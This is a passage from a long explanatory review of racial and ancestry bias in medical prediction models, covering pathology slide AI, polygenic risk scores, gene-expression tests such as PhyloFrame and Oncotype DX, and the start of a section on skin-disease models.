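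Standard corrections, such as giving more weight to patients from under-represented groups during training, reduced the gaps only slightly. This would be expected if the problem is a lack of variety among those patients. Counting 20 patients five times each gives them more influence on the model, but the training data still includes only 20 patients' tumours.

Foundation models are large models that developers pretrain on broad, mostly unlabelled data and then adapt to particular tasks. In a slide model, a foundation model supplies the features in the second step, replacing a weaker network that often learned from everyday photographs. Vaidya and colleagues found that foundation models performed better than the weaker networks, even when those had the best available bias corrections, though some gaps between racial groups remained.

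One likely reason is that foundation models learn from slides prepared in many laboratories. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* argues that this should make them less sensitive to differences in stains and scanners, but notes that their performance still varies between hospitals.

The narrower gaps may also be a side effect of better overall performance. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.95 for White patients and 0.84 for Black patients. If a better model halves each group's shortfall from a perfect score of 1, the AUCs become 0.975 and 0.92, and the gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.055. Black patients would benefit more, but their shortfall would still be just over three times as large as White patients'.

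### Can a model recognise race from tissue?

Models can to some extent tell a patient's race from a tissue slide, which pathologists do not expect to be able to do. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict self-reported race, in five categories, from slides of 25 organs. The average AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.83 for sex and 0.73 for age group. The AUC for race was highest for skin (0.79), where pigment is a plausible clue. It was 0.75 for breast tissue and almost at chance for the pancreas (0.53).

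Models seem to recognise race much more easily from chest X-rays than from tissue slides, although the tests were not identical. Biased labels do extra harm when a model can identify a patient's group, so that extra harm is probably smaller for most tissue slides.

Models could recognise race simply because different groups have different diseases. To test this, Chen and colleagues sorted cases by the wording of the diagnosis and measured how well the models recognised race among cases with similar diagnoses. For breast tissue, the AUC fell only from 0.750 to 0.743. Mount Sinai also stains and scans its slides centrally, so differences between laboratories are less likely to explain the results than they would be in a collection such as TCGA.

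However, the diagnosis groups were broad, so a group labelled "invasive carcinoma" could still contain a different mix of subtypes for each race. The higher share of triple-negative cancers among Black women would not be enough to explain the result. If 20% of Black women's cancers and 10% of White women's were triple-negative, a model using only triple-negative status would distinguish the two groups with an AUC of (0.20 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.55.

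Chen and colleagues note that a model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it for diagnosis, and that a gap in performance between racial groups does not prove that it does. One way to test this would be to remove the racial information from a diagnostic model's features and check whether its diagnoses change.

### Disparities across 20 cancer types

In December 2025, a team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School published a broader comparison. The university's account, Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, describes tests of four pathology models on slides from many institutions, covering 20 cancer types. The models performed unequally across groups in about 29% of diagnostic tasks. For example, they were worse at distinguishing lung cancer subtypes in African American patients and in men, and breast cancer subtypes in younger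 patients. They also detected breast, kidney, thyroid and stomach cancer less accurately in some groups.

Harvard's 29% figure covers disparities by race, gender and age together, so the share of tasks with a racial disparity may be much lower. At the usual 5% significance level, about one comparison in 20 would also show a disparity by chance, even if a model worked equally well for everyone. With three independent comparisons per task, about one task in seven would show at least one false disparity. The 29% is about twice that, so chance is unlikely to explain most of it.

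Yu's team proposed three explanations: unequal sample sizes, differences in how common each cancer is, and mutations that models use as stand-ins for cancer type.

The team found that models sometimes performed worse in one group even when the groups were of similar size, so sample size, the most obvious explanation, can't be the only cause. More data could still help, because a group with more varied tumours might need more patients to reach the same accuracy.

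Differences in incidence can affect a model in two ways. If a cancer is rare in a group, the training data will contain few examples of it from that group, which is another form of the sample-size problem. A model that partly detects race may also learn that the cancer is less likely in that group and give its members lower scores. The resulting difference in sensitivity is a fault if the training data misrepresent the incidence at the hospital using the model, but not necessarily otherwise.

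The mutation explanation is the most specific to pathology. Some mutations change how a tumour looks, and a model may learn to recognise a cancer type partly by those changes. Suppose a mutation occurs in 60% of one group's tumours of a certain type and in 30% of another group's. If the model recognises 95% of tumours with the mutation and 80% of those without it, its sensitivity would be 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89% in the first group and 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80% = 84.5% in the second.

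Each part of this argument has some support. Vaidya and colleagues' glioma models show that slides can reveal a mutation, and *Pan cancer analyses reveal disparities in tumor genomic profiles* found notable racial differences in which genes were frequently mutated. But this shows only that the mechanism is possible. Its effect in the example was also limited, since a 30-point difference in mutation frequency produced a gap of only 4.5 points. A direct test would compare patients with the same cancer type and the same mutations. If the racial gap disappeared, mutations would be a good explanation for it.

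Yu attributes the inaccuracy to models extracting demographic information from slides and relying on it. Under the mutation explanation, the model in the example could perform worse in the second group even if it couldn't recognise race at all.

### How FAIR-Path reduced the disparities

The Harvard team also developed FAIR-Path, a training method that reduced the disparities by about 88%. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing pairs of examples. In outline, it works as follows:

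1. The model converts each slide into a list of features, which can be thought of as a position on a map.
2. Training moves slides of the same cancer type closer together, including slides from patients of different races.
3. Training moves slides of different cancer types further apart, including slides from patients of the same race.
4. The model learns to assign a cancer type to each region of the map.

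The training process does this by minimising a penalty. A simplified version of the usual contrastive penalty is:

penalty = −log [eˢ / (eˢ + eᵈ)]

Here s is the similarity between two slides of the same cancer type, and d is the similarity between two slides of different types. Suppose a Black patient's lung adenocarcinoma has a similarity of 0.2 to a White patient's adenocarcinoma and 0.6 to another Black patient's squamous cell carcinoma. The model is grouping these slides by race more than by cancer type, and the penalty is 0.91. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.40.

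The 88% reduction in the gap could come from higher accuracy in one group or lower accuracy in the other. For example, if accuracy was 90% in one group and 80% in another, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 1.2. Patients would benefit if this happened because accuracy in the second group rose to 88.8%, but not if it happened because accuracy in the first fell to 81.2%.

The figure could also be a count of disparities that stopped being statistically significant, in which case some gaps may have shrunk only slightly. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, gives the reduction as "up to 88.5%", which would make it a maximum rather than an average. The result combines race, gender and age, so the reduction for race alone may be different.

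FAIR-Path's success does not contradict the earlier proof that discarding information about a patient's group cannot improve accuracy when new patients resemble the training patients. That proof applies to a model that has already learned everything useful from its data. A model trained on few patients from a group can mistake accidental patterns for signs of disease, and a contrastive penalty may prevent some of those mistakes. The penalty could still do harm by removing useful features, such as signs of TNBC, which are more common in Black women because they have higher rates of the disease.

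*FLEX* (Huang, 2025), another recent method with a similar aim, uses existing medical knowledge to suppress features that reflect the hospital or the patient's group. Ordinary models sometimes gave a lot of weight to background tissue, while models trained with FLEX concentrated on the tumour. This suggests that part of the problem comes from irrelevant detail in the images rather than real differences between patients' cancers.

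### Differences in immune cells and connective tissue

Tumours from different racial groups show real differences, mostly in the tissue around the cancer cells. This tissue includes immune cells and stroma, the connective tissue that supports the tumour. Both are visible on ordinary stained slides, so a model can use them.

Alamukii, Kovács and colleagues (2025), in *Immune-stromal heterogeneity in breast cancer across diverse ancestries*, analysed gene activity in more than 13,000 breast tumours from six ancestry groups. They sorted the tumours into "hot", "moderate" and "cold" by immune activity. The main influences were PAM50 subtype, patient age and disease stage, but some differences between ancestries remained. European and East Asian tumours had more stroma. African ancestry was associated with higher immune scores and greater activity of BTLA, a protein that restrains T cells. This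 fits Martini and colleagues' finding of more numerous but less active immune cells in TNBC.

Alamukii and colleagues also report that European ancestry was generally associated with higher immune activity across subtypes. This can be consistent with the result for African ancestry, because basal-like tumours are more often hot and are more common in women of African ancestry. Suppose 60% of basal-like and 20% of other tumours are hot in European women, compared with 55% and 15% in African women. If basal-like tumours make up 10% of the European group's cancers and 30% of the African group's, then 24% of all tumours are hot in the European group and 27% in the African group. The African group has the higher share overall, although its share is lower within each subtype. This may not explain the published results, but it shows why comparisons of tissue between ancestries need to account for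 subtype.

The review *Genomic and epigenomic diversity of breast cancer across Western and MENA populations* describes an analysis of TCGA in which gene activity varied with women's ancestry proportions, even among tumours of the same subtype.

The evidence on immune activity in prostate tumours is mixed. *Comparative genomics reveals distinct immune oncologic pathways in African American men* (Awasthi, 2020) found high immune content in 37.8% of African American men's tumours and 21.9% of European American men's. But *Racial variation in the advanced prostate cancer genome* (2025) found that genes that respond to interferon-gamma, a signal that activates immune cells, were less active in African American men's tumours. That study looked at cancers that had spread and no longer responded to hormone-lowering treatment, so the immune response may have changed by then. It also included only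 26 African American men among 445 patients, so the difference may not be reliable.

All these studies measured gene activity, so they do not show how much the slides differ in ways a model could detect. An average difference between groups can also be small compared with the variation within each group. A model that predicts a patient's outlook from immune cells is at greatest risk of error, because the same number of immune cells could indicate a different outlook if they are less active.

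### A prostate cancer model for African American men

If tissue differs between groups, a separate model for each group might be more accurate. *Computationally Derived Image Signature of Stromal Morphology Is Prognostic of Prostate Cancer* (2020) tested this idea in 334 men, about half of them African American, who had their prostates removed because of cancer. The models predicted whether the cancer would return, as shown by a rise in the blood protein PSA.

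The method measured cell nuclei in the stroma instead of using tiles and learned features. Software found the nuclei and calculated 242 measurements, such as their shape, direction and arrangement. The researchers trained a model on the African American men among 127 patients from a Philadelphia hospital. They tested it on African American men in two other sets, one of 62 patients from the same hospital and one of 145 from Cleveland and New York.

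The AUC was 0.87 in the first test set and 0.77 in the second. Men the model classed as high-risk had recurrences at 4.7 times the rate of low-risk men in the first set and 5.7 times in the second. The second ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 22, because that set included only about 70 African American men.

The model performed better than Kattan and CAPRA-S, two standard risk calculators that use clinical information such as PSA and tumour grade. Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers set the thresholds for high risk. According to *Population-specific prediction of prostate cancer recurrence based on stromal morphology features* (2024), a patent on the method, they chose the model's threshold to separate high-risk from low-risk men as strongly as possible in the training data. For the calculators, they used a fixed 50% risk of recurrence. This difference would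 affect the comparison of recurrence rates but not of AUCs.

It is unclear whether the separate model was better than a stromal model trained on men of both races. The risk calculators do not use stromal measurements, so beating them may show only that stroma is informative. To show that a separate model is useful, researchers would have to test both models on African American men. The patent describes training a combined model, but the only advantage claimed in the 2020 study's abstract is over the calculators.

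The models trained on White men failed to predict recurrence in White men. Greater genetic diversity among the White patients, a possible explanation given in the patent, is doubtful because people with African ancestry generally have more genetic diversity. With only about 60 training patients per group, the success in one group and the failure in the other may have been partly luck.

Later work gives some support to using one model for all racial groups. *Machine learning on H&E slides could help identify patients that would benefit* describes Histotyping, a single prostate cancer model that worked in a diverse group of patients. Its developers still think separate versions for each race might eventually be necessary.

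### A Chinese model tested on American slides

Most of the models in this section were trained on data from American patients. In *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence system for triple-negative breast cancer*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues instead used data from 2,045 patients at a hospital in Hangzhou. Their system, TRIP, identifies TNBC from ordinary stained slides without the usual protein tests. They tested it at other Chinese hospitals and on TCGA, whose patients mostly have European ancestry.

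| Test patients | AUC for identifying TNBC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital, Hangzhou | 0.980 | 0.958–0.996 |
| Sir Run Run Shaw Hospital, Zhejiang | 0.936 | 0.907–0.962 |
| Shandong Provincial Hospital | 0.916 | 0.848–0.959 |
| TCGA | 0.890 | 0.841–0.929 |
| Central Hospital of Wuhan | 0.860 | 0.779–0.930 |

The AUC fell by 9 points between Hangzhou and TCGA, but it fell by 12 points between Hangzhou and Wuhan, where the patients were also Chinese. The TCGA slides were also older, from patients diagnosed or treated between 1988 and 2013. Moving a model to any new hospital seems to reduce its accuracy, and there is no sign in these results that accuracy falls further when the patients' ancestry changes. However, the intervals are wide enough that a modest effect of ancestry is still possible.

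The good result on TCGA suggests that the main visible signs of TNBC are similar in Chinese and European patients. The system relied on features such as abnormal nuclei and dead tissue, which pathologists also associate with aggressive cancers. It used surgical tissue, so it may work less well on the small biopsies used to plan treatment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, tested a different model, BRAVE, on biopsies. BRAVE predicted oestrogen-receptor status with an average AUC of 0.83 at seven outside hospitals.

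Researchers could separately analyse the 180 breast cancer patients of African ancestry in TCGA, since an overall result reveals little about them. If a fifth of them had triple-negative breast cancer, the AUC for this group would have a margin of error of about 7 points. That would be small enough to detect a gap as large as the one Vaidya and colleagues found for lung cancer, but probably not the smaller gap they found for breast cancer.

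## Do genetic risk scores and gene-expression models transfer between ancestries?

Genetic risk scores developed in people of European ancestry lose much of their accuracy in people of African ancestry. For breast cancer, newer scores that use data from women of African ancestry recover some of that accuracy. Models that use gene activity in tumours to recognise the main subtypes of breast cancer transfer well between ancestries. Predicting a patient's outcome is harder, and studies disagree about whether the leading test, which measures 21 genes, works as well for Black women as for White women.

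### How a polygenic risk score works

A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a person's risk of a disease:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is the number of copies of a variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2). Each β is that variant's weight, which researchers estimate from a genome-wide association study (GWAS). For a disease, the weight is usually the logarithm of an odds ratio. If each copy of a variant multiplies the odds of breast cancer by 1.10, its weight is ln 1.10 = 0.095, and two copies add 0.19 to a woman's score. Some scores use a few hundred variants and others use millions.

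Most of these variants are markers that do not cause disease themselves. People inherit DNA in blocks, so a harmless variant often comes with a nearby one that affects the disease. A GWAS detects the association but often cannot identify which variant is responsible.

### Why scores lose accuracy in another population

A marker is useful only if it accompanies the causal variant, and that can differ between populations. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* gives a formula for a marker's apparent effect, which can be rearranged as:

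marker's effect = causal variant's effect × (share of chromosomes with the marker that carry the causal variant − share of chromosomes without the marker that carry it)

Suppose each copy of a causal variant adds 0.20 to the log odds of breast cancer in two populations. Among 100 chromosomes from each, the marker and the causal variant occur as follows:

| Chromosome carries | Population A | Population B |
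|---|---|---|
| Marker and causal variant | 18 | 4 |
| Marker only | 2 | 16 |
| Causal variant only | 2 | 16 |
| Neither | 78 | 64 |

In population A, 18 of the 20 chromosomes with the marker carry the causal variant (90%), compared with 2 of the 80 without it (2.5%). The marker's effect is the causal variant's effect multiplied by the difference between these shares, or 0.20 × 0.875 = 0.175. In population B, 20% of chromosomes carry the causal variant whether or not they have the marker, so the marker's effect is zero. A score developed in population A would still add 0.175 for each copy of the marker in population B, where the marker is unrelated to risk. Many such markers add noise to the score.

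The two populations in this example differ only in the correlation between the variants; each variant is equally common in both, and the causal variant is equally harmful. Such correlations generally extend over shorter stretches of DNA in African populations, so a marker chosen in Europeans is less likely to track the causal variant there.

Differences in variant frequency also reduce accuracy. A variant contributes 2f(1 − f)β² to the variance in scores, where f is its frequency and β is its effect size. If it has a frequency of 40% in one population and 2% in another, it contributes about twelve times as much in the first. A European GWAS also has little chance of detecting variants that are rare in Europeans, such as the Duffy-null allele.

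The causal variants themselves may have different effects between ancestries, but this is probably a smaller problem. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* cites a correlation of 0.94 between genetic effects on height in European and African ancestry backgrounds. It also shows that similar average effects could hide effects that vary with each person's overall ancestry. For breast cancer, *Genetic and Cellular Architecture of Breast Cancer Risk in Multi-Ancestry Studies* estimated that 8,308 markers had an effect in African-ancestry data and 5,235 in European-ancestry data. The difference could be due to chance, and the results suggest a broadly shared genetic basis.

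*Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* warns that average scores can differ between groups even when average risk does not. If the marker in the example had a frequency of 50% in population B instead of 20%, the average score in that population would rise by 2 × 0.30 × 0.175 = 0.105, even though the marker has no effect on risk there. Using the same cut-off in both populations would then flag too many women in population B.

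*Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* cites research on 17 traits in which genetic risk scores trained on people of European ancestry were about 37% less accurate in people of South Asian ancestry, 50% less in those of East Asian ancestry and 78% less in those of African ancestry. For substance use, the scores kept only 3.8% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry, according to *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*. Cultural and environmental differences may explain this larger loss.

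### New breast cancer scores for women of African ancestry

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved polygenic risk prediction models for breast cancer subtypes*, developed scores using data from 17,391 women of African ancestry with breast cancer and 18,800 without it. They also used data from 94,075 people of European ancestry, according to the Frederick National Laboratory, a US government cancer laboratory that took part. Combining the data makes sense if the two groups share most causal variants, because the European-ancestry data can help to identify those variants, while the African-ancestry data show which markers predict risk in women of African ancestry.

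| Score | AUC in main test (95% interval) | AUC in outside studies (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any breast cancer | 0.612 (0.596–0.628) | 0.611 (0.579–0.642) |
| Oestrogen-receptor-positive | 0.621 (0.605–0.636) | 0.640 (0.596–0.681) |
| Oestrogen-receptor-negative | 0.611 (0.591–0.632) | 0.605 (0.555–0.657) |
| Triple-negative | 0.639 (0.613–0.665) | 0.652 (0.596–0.709) |
| Triple-negative, 162 variants | 0.626 (0.600–0.652) | 0.655 (0.594–0.715) |

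The full score for triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC) uses 554,959 variants. The 162-variant version is almost as accurate and would be cheaper to use. The scores still performed well in the outside studies, though these included only 101 women with TNBC.

UChicago Medicine's *New genetic tools offer more accurate breast cancer prediction for women* (2026) compares these results with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.58 for earlier models, which makes the latest advance look larger than it was. *Genome-wide association analyses of breast cancer in women of African ancestry* (2024) had already reported an AUC of 0.60 for breast cancer overall. Much of the improvement over European-derived scores therefore came before 2026, although the two studies tested different women.

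Breast cancer risk scores still work somewhat better for women of European ancestry. *Performance of different polygenic risk scores for breast cancer risk prediction* (Tanha, Law and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scores on British and Australian women. A leading 313-variant score had an AUC of 0.64 in British women of European ancestry and 0.57 in those of African ancestry. Only 27 of the African-ancestry women developed breast cancer, so the AUC for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.68. However, the 0.57 estimate matches the range UChicago Medicine gives for earlier models.

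If scores follow a bell curve, a fall in AUC from 0.64 to 0.57 means that a score captures only about a quarter as much of the variation in risk. At an AUC of 0.64, women who develop cancer score on average 0.51 standard deviations higher than those who do not. At 0.57, the difference is 0.25. The variation captured depends on the square of this difference, and (0.25 / 0.51)² is about 0.24. This loss of about 76% is close to the 78% found for other traits. By the same calculation, a score with an AUC of 0.61 captures roughly 60% as much as one with an AUC of 0.64.

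### What an AUC of 0.64 allows in practice

A score with an AUC of 0.64 can identify a small group of women at unusually high risk, but it cannot predict which women will get cancer. UChicago Medicine reports that women of African ancestry in the top 1% of scores had a 25.7% lifetime risk of breast cancer. Women in the top 1% of scores for triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC) had a 7.4% lifetime risk of that subtype, so more than nine in ten would never develop it.

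Most TNBC would also occur outside the high-risk group. With an AUC of 0.64 and normally distributed scores, the top 1% of scores would include only about 3% of the women who develop TNBC, and the top 10% about 22%. About 31% of these women would have below-average scores, so a low score is a poor reason to skip screening.

Genetic risk scores are more useful when combined with other information, such as family history. Women whose scores for overall breast cancer were in the top 1%, and who also had a mother, sister or daughter with the disease, had a lifetime risk above 50%. UChicago Medicine suggests that high-risk women could benefit from starting screening at age 32 instead of 40 or 45. The study calculated risks but did not test whether earlier screening saves lives. That question matters particularly for triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC), which can grow quickly between appointments.

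For comparison, Tanha and colleagues estimated that women of European ancestry in the top 5% had about 2.5 times the average risk. That is similar to the risk from a harmful mutation in ATM or CHEK2, two genes that doctors already test. Even so, the Frederick National Laboratory says that polygenic scores are not yet widely used in clinics.

The new scores may not work equally well across Africa, because Li and colleagues studied mainly African American women and women of West African ancestry. *Genome-wide association study identifies common variants associated with breast cancer*, a study of 2,485 South African patients and 1,101 other South Africans, found that a European-derived score explained only 0.79% of the variation in risk. It also found two new risk regions, but neither was linked to risk in data from people of West African ancestry. These links may be specific to southern Africa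 or false positives.

*Genetic and Nongenetic Risk Factors for Breast Cancer Risk Estimation* found that, among 1,686 women in Nigeria, Cameroon and Uganda, adding genetic information to other risk factors made risk estimates more accurate. Combining the two is a practical approach where genetic scores alone are weak.

The TNBC score shows that common variants help predict which women of African ancestry get TNBC, but it does not explain why the disease is more common in Black women. Comparing average scores between Black and White women would not explain this either, since the averages can differ for reasons unrelated to risk.

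### PhyloFrame and gene activity in tumours

A polygenic score uses inherited DNA, which stays almost the same throughout life. Gene-expression models use gene activity in a tumour, which also depends on the cancer's own mutations, the surrounding cells and the patient's health. If a cancer subtype changes the activity of the same genes in every population, a gene-expression model can transfer well between ancestries even when a polygenic score does not.

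PhyloFrame is a method for making such models more reliable across ancestries. The University of Florida (2025), where its developers work, presented it as a way to improve prediction, diagnosis and treatment for everyone. Smith, Cahill and Graim (2023), in *Equitable machine learning counteracts ancestral bias in precision medicine*, describe the method in a preprint. It needs gene activity from a set of tumours and a label for each one, but not the patients' ancestry. It also uses two public resources: HumanBase, which maps how genes interact in each tissue, and gnomAD, which supplied variant frequencies from 125,748 people in 17 ancestry groups. The method has five steps:

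1. A regression model selects a small set of genes that distinguish the two types of tumour. A penalty called LASSO sets the weights of most other genes to zero.
2. PhyloFrame finds those genes in the interaction network and adds their neighbours, and their neighbours' neighbours, as candidates.
3. It keeps candidates with variants that are more common in one ancestry group than in the others. The measure is the variant's frequency in that group minus its average frequency in the other 16. For example, a variant with a frequency of 12% in one group and an average of 2% elsewhere scores 0.10.
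4. From these, it selects genes whose activity varies a lot between the training tumours.
5. It fits the model again with the selected genes included. A different penalty, called ridge, shrinks their weights but does not remove them.

The idea came from comparing two breast cancer models, one trained on 665 patients of European ancestry and the other on 90 of African ancestry. The models selected mostly different genes, but those genes were closely connected in the network. Genes near those selected in European patients might therefore be informative in patients of other ancestries.

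Smith and colleagues compared PhyloFrame with an ordinary LASSO model that used the same number of genes. The average AUCs for patients of African ancestry were:

| Cancer | Task | Ordinary model | PhyloFrame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Basal-like or luminal | 0.99–1 | 0.99–1 |
| Thyroid | Stage label M0 or MX | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Uterine | Endometrioid or serous | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The thyroid and uterine figures come from models trained on patients of mixed ancestry. PhyloFrame also tended to do better in other ancestry groups, but its advantage was small for thyroid models trained only on European patients. Among those models that performed better than chance, PhyloFrame's average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary model.

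The largest improvement, in the thyroid task, is hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues describe the task as predicting whether a tumour would spread. But in cancer staging, M0 means doctors found no distant spread, while MX means they could not assess it. The model may therefore have learned to recognise differences between hospitals' records or patients rather than signs of spread.

The breast cancer result is also encouraging for ordinary models. Basal-like and luminal tumours differ so much in gene activity that models trained on European patients could rank them almost perfectly in every ancestry group. PhyloFrame correctly identified significantly more cases among patients with mostly African ancestry. But both models had AUCs above 0.99, so the ordinary model's errors probably came mainly from its threshold, and adjusting it might have fixed many of them without adding any genes.

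Smith and colleagues also tested the breast cancer models on 26 women with TNBC: nine African Americans, six Ghanaians and eleven Ethiopians. Among the Ethiopians, the typical PhyloFrame model classified nine of the eleven tumours (82%) as basal-like, and the typical ordinary model classified eight (73%). Because all 26 women had TNBC, the test could not measure false alarms, and a model that labelled every tumour basal-like would have scored 100%.

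PhyloFrame models trained on different groups of European patients shared 47% of their genes on average, compared with 2% for the ordinary models. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign of less overfitting. Some of the overlap comes from the method itself, though, because PhyloFrame uses the same network and population frequencies to choose genes for every model.

The journal version, *Equitable machine learning counteracts ancestral bias in precision medicine* (2025), adds tests on fourteen diverse datasets, which provide broader evidence than the 26 patients in the preprint. It reports that performance was lower for patients who were genetically more distant from the training data, and that PhyloFrame reduced this loss.

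### The 21-gene test in Black women

Oncotype DX, the most widely studied gene-expression test in breast cancer, measures the activity of 21 genes in a tumour and gives a recurrence score from 0 to 100. Doctors use it for early cancers that have hormone receptors and do not overproduce HER2, so it is not a test for TNBC. A high score means the cancer is more likely to return and chemotherapy is more likely to help. Only about 5% to 6% of the women in the studies behind the test were Black, according to *Lower Oncotype DX Scores Seem Less Accurate for Black Women*.

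Black women with breast cancer tend to have higher 21-gene recurrence scores than White women. In *Racial/ethnic differences in 21-gene recurrence score and survival*, an analysis of 140,133 patients, their odds of a score of 26 or more were 1.19 times those of White women. This difference is not a fault in the test if Black women's tumours are more aggressive. It matters more whether the same score corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

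A large 2021 study led by Kent Hoskins suggests that a gene-expression score for breast cancer does not transfer between ancestries. Black women had a higher risk of dying from breast cancer than White women with similar scores, and Medicine Matters reports that the relative difference was largest at low scores. Black women's risk was 2.54 times as high as White women's for scores of 0 to 10, 1.64 times as high for 11 to 25, and 1.48 times as high for scores above 25.

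The test also seemed to rank Black women's risk less accurately. Among women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, the ASCO Post gives a C index of 0.656 for Black women and 0.700 for White women. The C index is similar to the AUC but accounts for how long patients survive. The evidence for this difference may be weaker than the reported p-value of 0.002 implies, because the confidence intervals (0.592–0.720 and 0.677–0.722) would suggest a p-value of about 0.2 for two separate groups.

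Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions. Petrik, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *The Assessment of Race, the 21-Gene Recurrence Score, and Breast Cancer Outcomes*, followed 766 Black and 1,811 White patients in an American health system. After adjustment, Black patients had a 49% higher risk of death than White patients, and a 73% higher risk among those with recurrence scores of 0 to 16. But their cancers did not return significantly more often, and the effect of race did not differ significantly between score groups. The study counted deaths from any cause, so other illnesses could explain part of the difference in deaths. Its recurrence records were incomplete, which could have hidden a real difference.

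Abou Zeidane, Hauk and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic consistency of oncotype DX® molecular assay across racial groups*, found no clear difference in outcomes between Black and White women at a Cleveland hospital. After five years, 90.7% of Black women and 90.4% of White women were alive without a recurrence. But the study included only 142 Black women. Their adjusted risk of death was 1.12 times that of White women, with an interval from 0.57 to 2.21, so the result is compatible with the 49% increase that Petrik and colleagues found.

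The test can still identify who needs chemotherapy even if one group has higher mortality than another at the same score. In *Racial differences in predictive value of the 21-gene recurrence score assay*, chemotherapy was associated with a 27% lower risk of breast cancer death in White women and a 25% lower risk in Black women, among those with scores above 25. Only the result for White women was statistically significant, but the study had 10,697 White women and 1,282 Black women, so the nearly equal estimates are more informative than the difference in significance. Another study, summarised in JNCCN 360 (2024), concluded that the score was a valid guide to the benefit of chemotherapy in Black, Hispanic and White women.

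*Prognostic and Predictive Insights From Genomic Assays for Breast Cancer* (2025), a review of 21-, 50- and 70-gene tests, reaches a similar conclusion. Subgroup analyses of two randomised trials showed no apparent racial difference in how well the 21-gene score predicted treatment benefit. Racial differences in outcomes remained after adjustment for test results and tumour subtype, so social conditions and care probably matter too. Black women may have a higher risk than White women with the same score, so the review calls for research into calibration.

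### Models that treat ancestry as a continuum

Most of these studies divide patients into groups, but accuracy also varies within groups. Ding, Hou and colleagues found in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (2023) that polygenic scores became less accurate roughly in proportion to a person's genetic distance from the training data, even among people with the same ancestry label.

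Genetic distance is a poor guide to a score's accuracy for any one person, however. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability* that socioeconomic measures explained the variation in accuracy about as well as genetic distance did. The effect of distance also depended on the trait. As distance increased, accuracy fell quickly to near zero for several immune traits, but scores for type 2 diabetes identified a larger share of cases.

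Some researchers are now building models that directly use a patient's position on the ancestry continuum. *Bridging ancestry gaps in genomic risk prediction with tabular foundation models* (Das and Cui, 2026) adapts TabPFN, a foundation model for tables of data. TabPFN can learn a new task from labelled examples supplied with a query, without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. In simulations, the standard model failed when the effects of variants changed with ancestry, so Das and Cui trained it further on 190 artificial tasks in which effects did change. The new version was more accurate for all four heart and blood-vessel conditions tested. When the examples came only from people of European ancestry, it also lost less accuracy with genetic distance than a standard regression model.

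Li and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups*, applied a similar approach to cancer outcomes. For each new patient, their method works as follows:

1. It places patients on a genetic map with 30 coordinates and finds the 100 White or African-ancestry patients closest to the new one.
2. It adds more distant patients whose tumour data resemble those of the first 100, comparing only patients with the same outcome.
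3. TabPFN uses the tumour data and outcomes of all these patients as examples, then predicts the new patient's outcome.

Li and Cui prove that the best possible model using exact genetic position is at least as accurate as the best possible model using ancestry groups. Position determines the group, so the first model has all the information available to the second. The proof does not guarantee better results with limited data, because few patients may be close to any given position. Step 2 is meant to reduce that problem.

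They tested the method on African-ancestry patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). The 18 tasks covered three cancers (breast, kidney and uterine), three types of molecular data and two outcomes: death and cancer progression, each within two years. The full method had the highest average AUC in 10 tasks, TabPFN with examples only from African-ancestry patients in six, and the version without step 2 in two. The full method did worse than TabPFN with only African-ancestry examples at predicting breast cancer survival from gene activity (0.63 versus 0.67).

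The outcome labels raise a more serious doubt. Li and Cui count 397 of 965 breast cancer patients, or 41%, as having died within two years, which is implausibly high for a collection of mostly operable cancers. The uterine cancer count, 166 of 438, also looks too high. Li and Cui say they excluded patients whose follow-up ended before two years, but the counts suggest some of those patients may have been recorded as deaths. If so, the models partly predicted how long hospitals stayed in contact with patients. The kidney cancer count, 82 of 405, is more plausible, and the full method was best in four of the six kidney tasks.

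## Which other diseases differ by ancestry in ways that mislead models?

Models for skin disease, diabetes and heart disease can also fail because a disease, a test result or a genetic variant differs between ancestries. Several studies found that skin disease models are less accurate on dark skin, though some newer models show no clear drop. A diabetes risk score misses many more future cases in Black men with a common inherited enzyme deficiency. One heart disease is more common in Black Americans. Ultrasound software detects it about equally well in Black and White patients, but one program gives more false alarms in Black patients. Doctors have misread Black patients' genetic tests for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, but the effect on models has only been inferred.

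### Redness on dark skin

Inflamed skin turns red because blood vessels near the surface widen. Skin pigment hides much of that colour, so inflammation on dark skin often looks purple, brown or grey. According to *CAMEO* (2026), doctors therefore underdiagnose eczema on darker skin or underrate its severity, although the disease is more common and more often severe in Black and Hispanic patients.

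Skin colour is a poor guide to ancestry, since people from West Africa and southern India can have equally dark skin. Most studies group patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light) to type VI (very dark) and originally described how skin reacts to sunlight.

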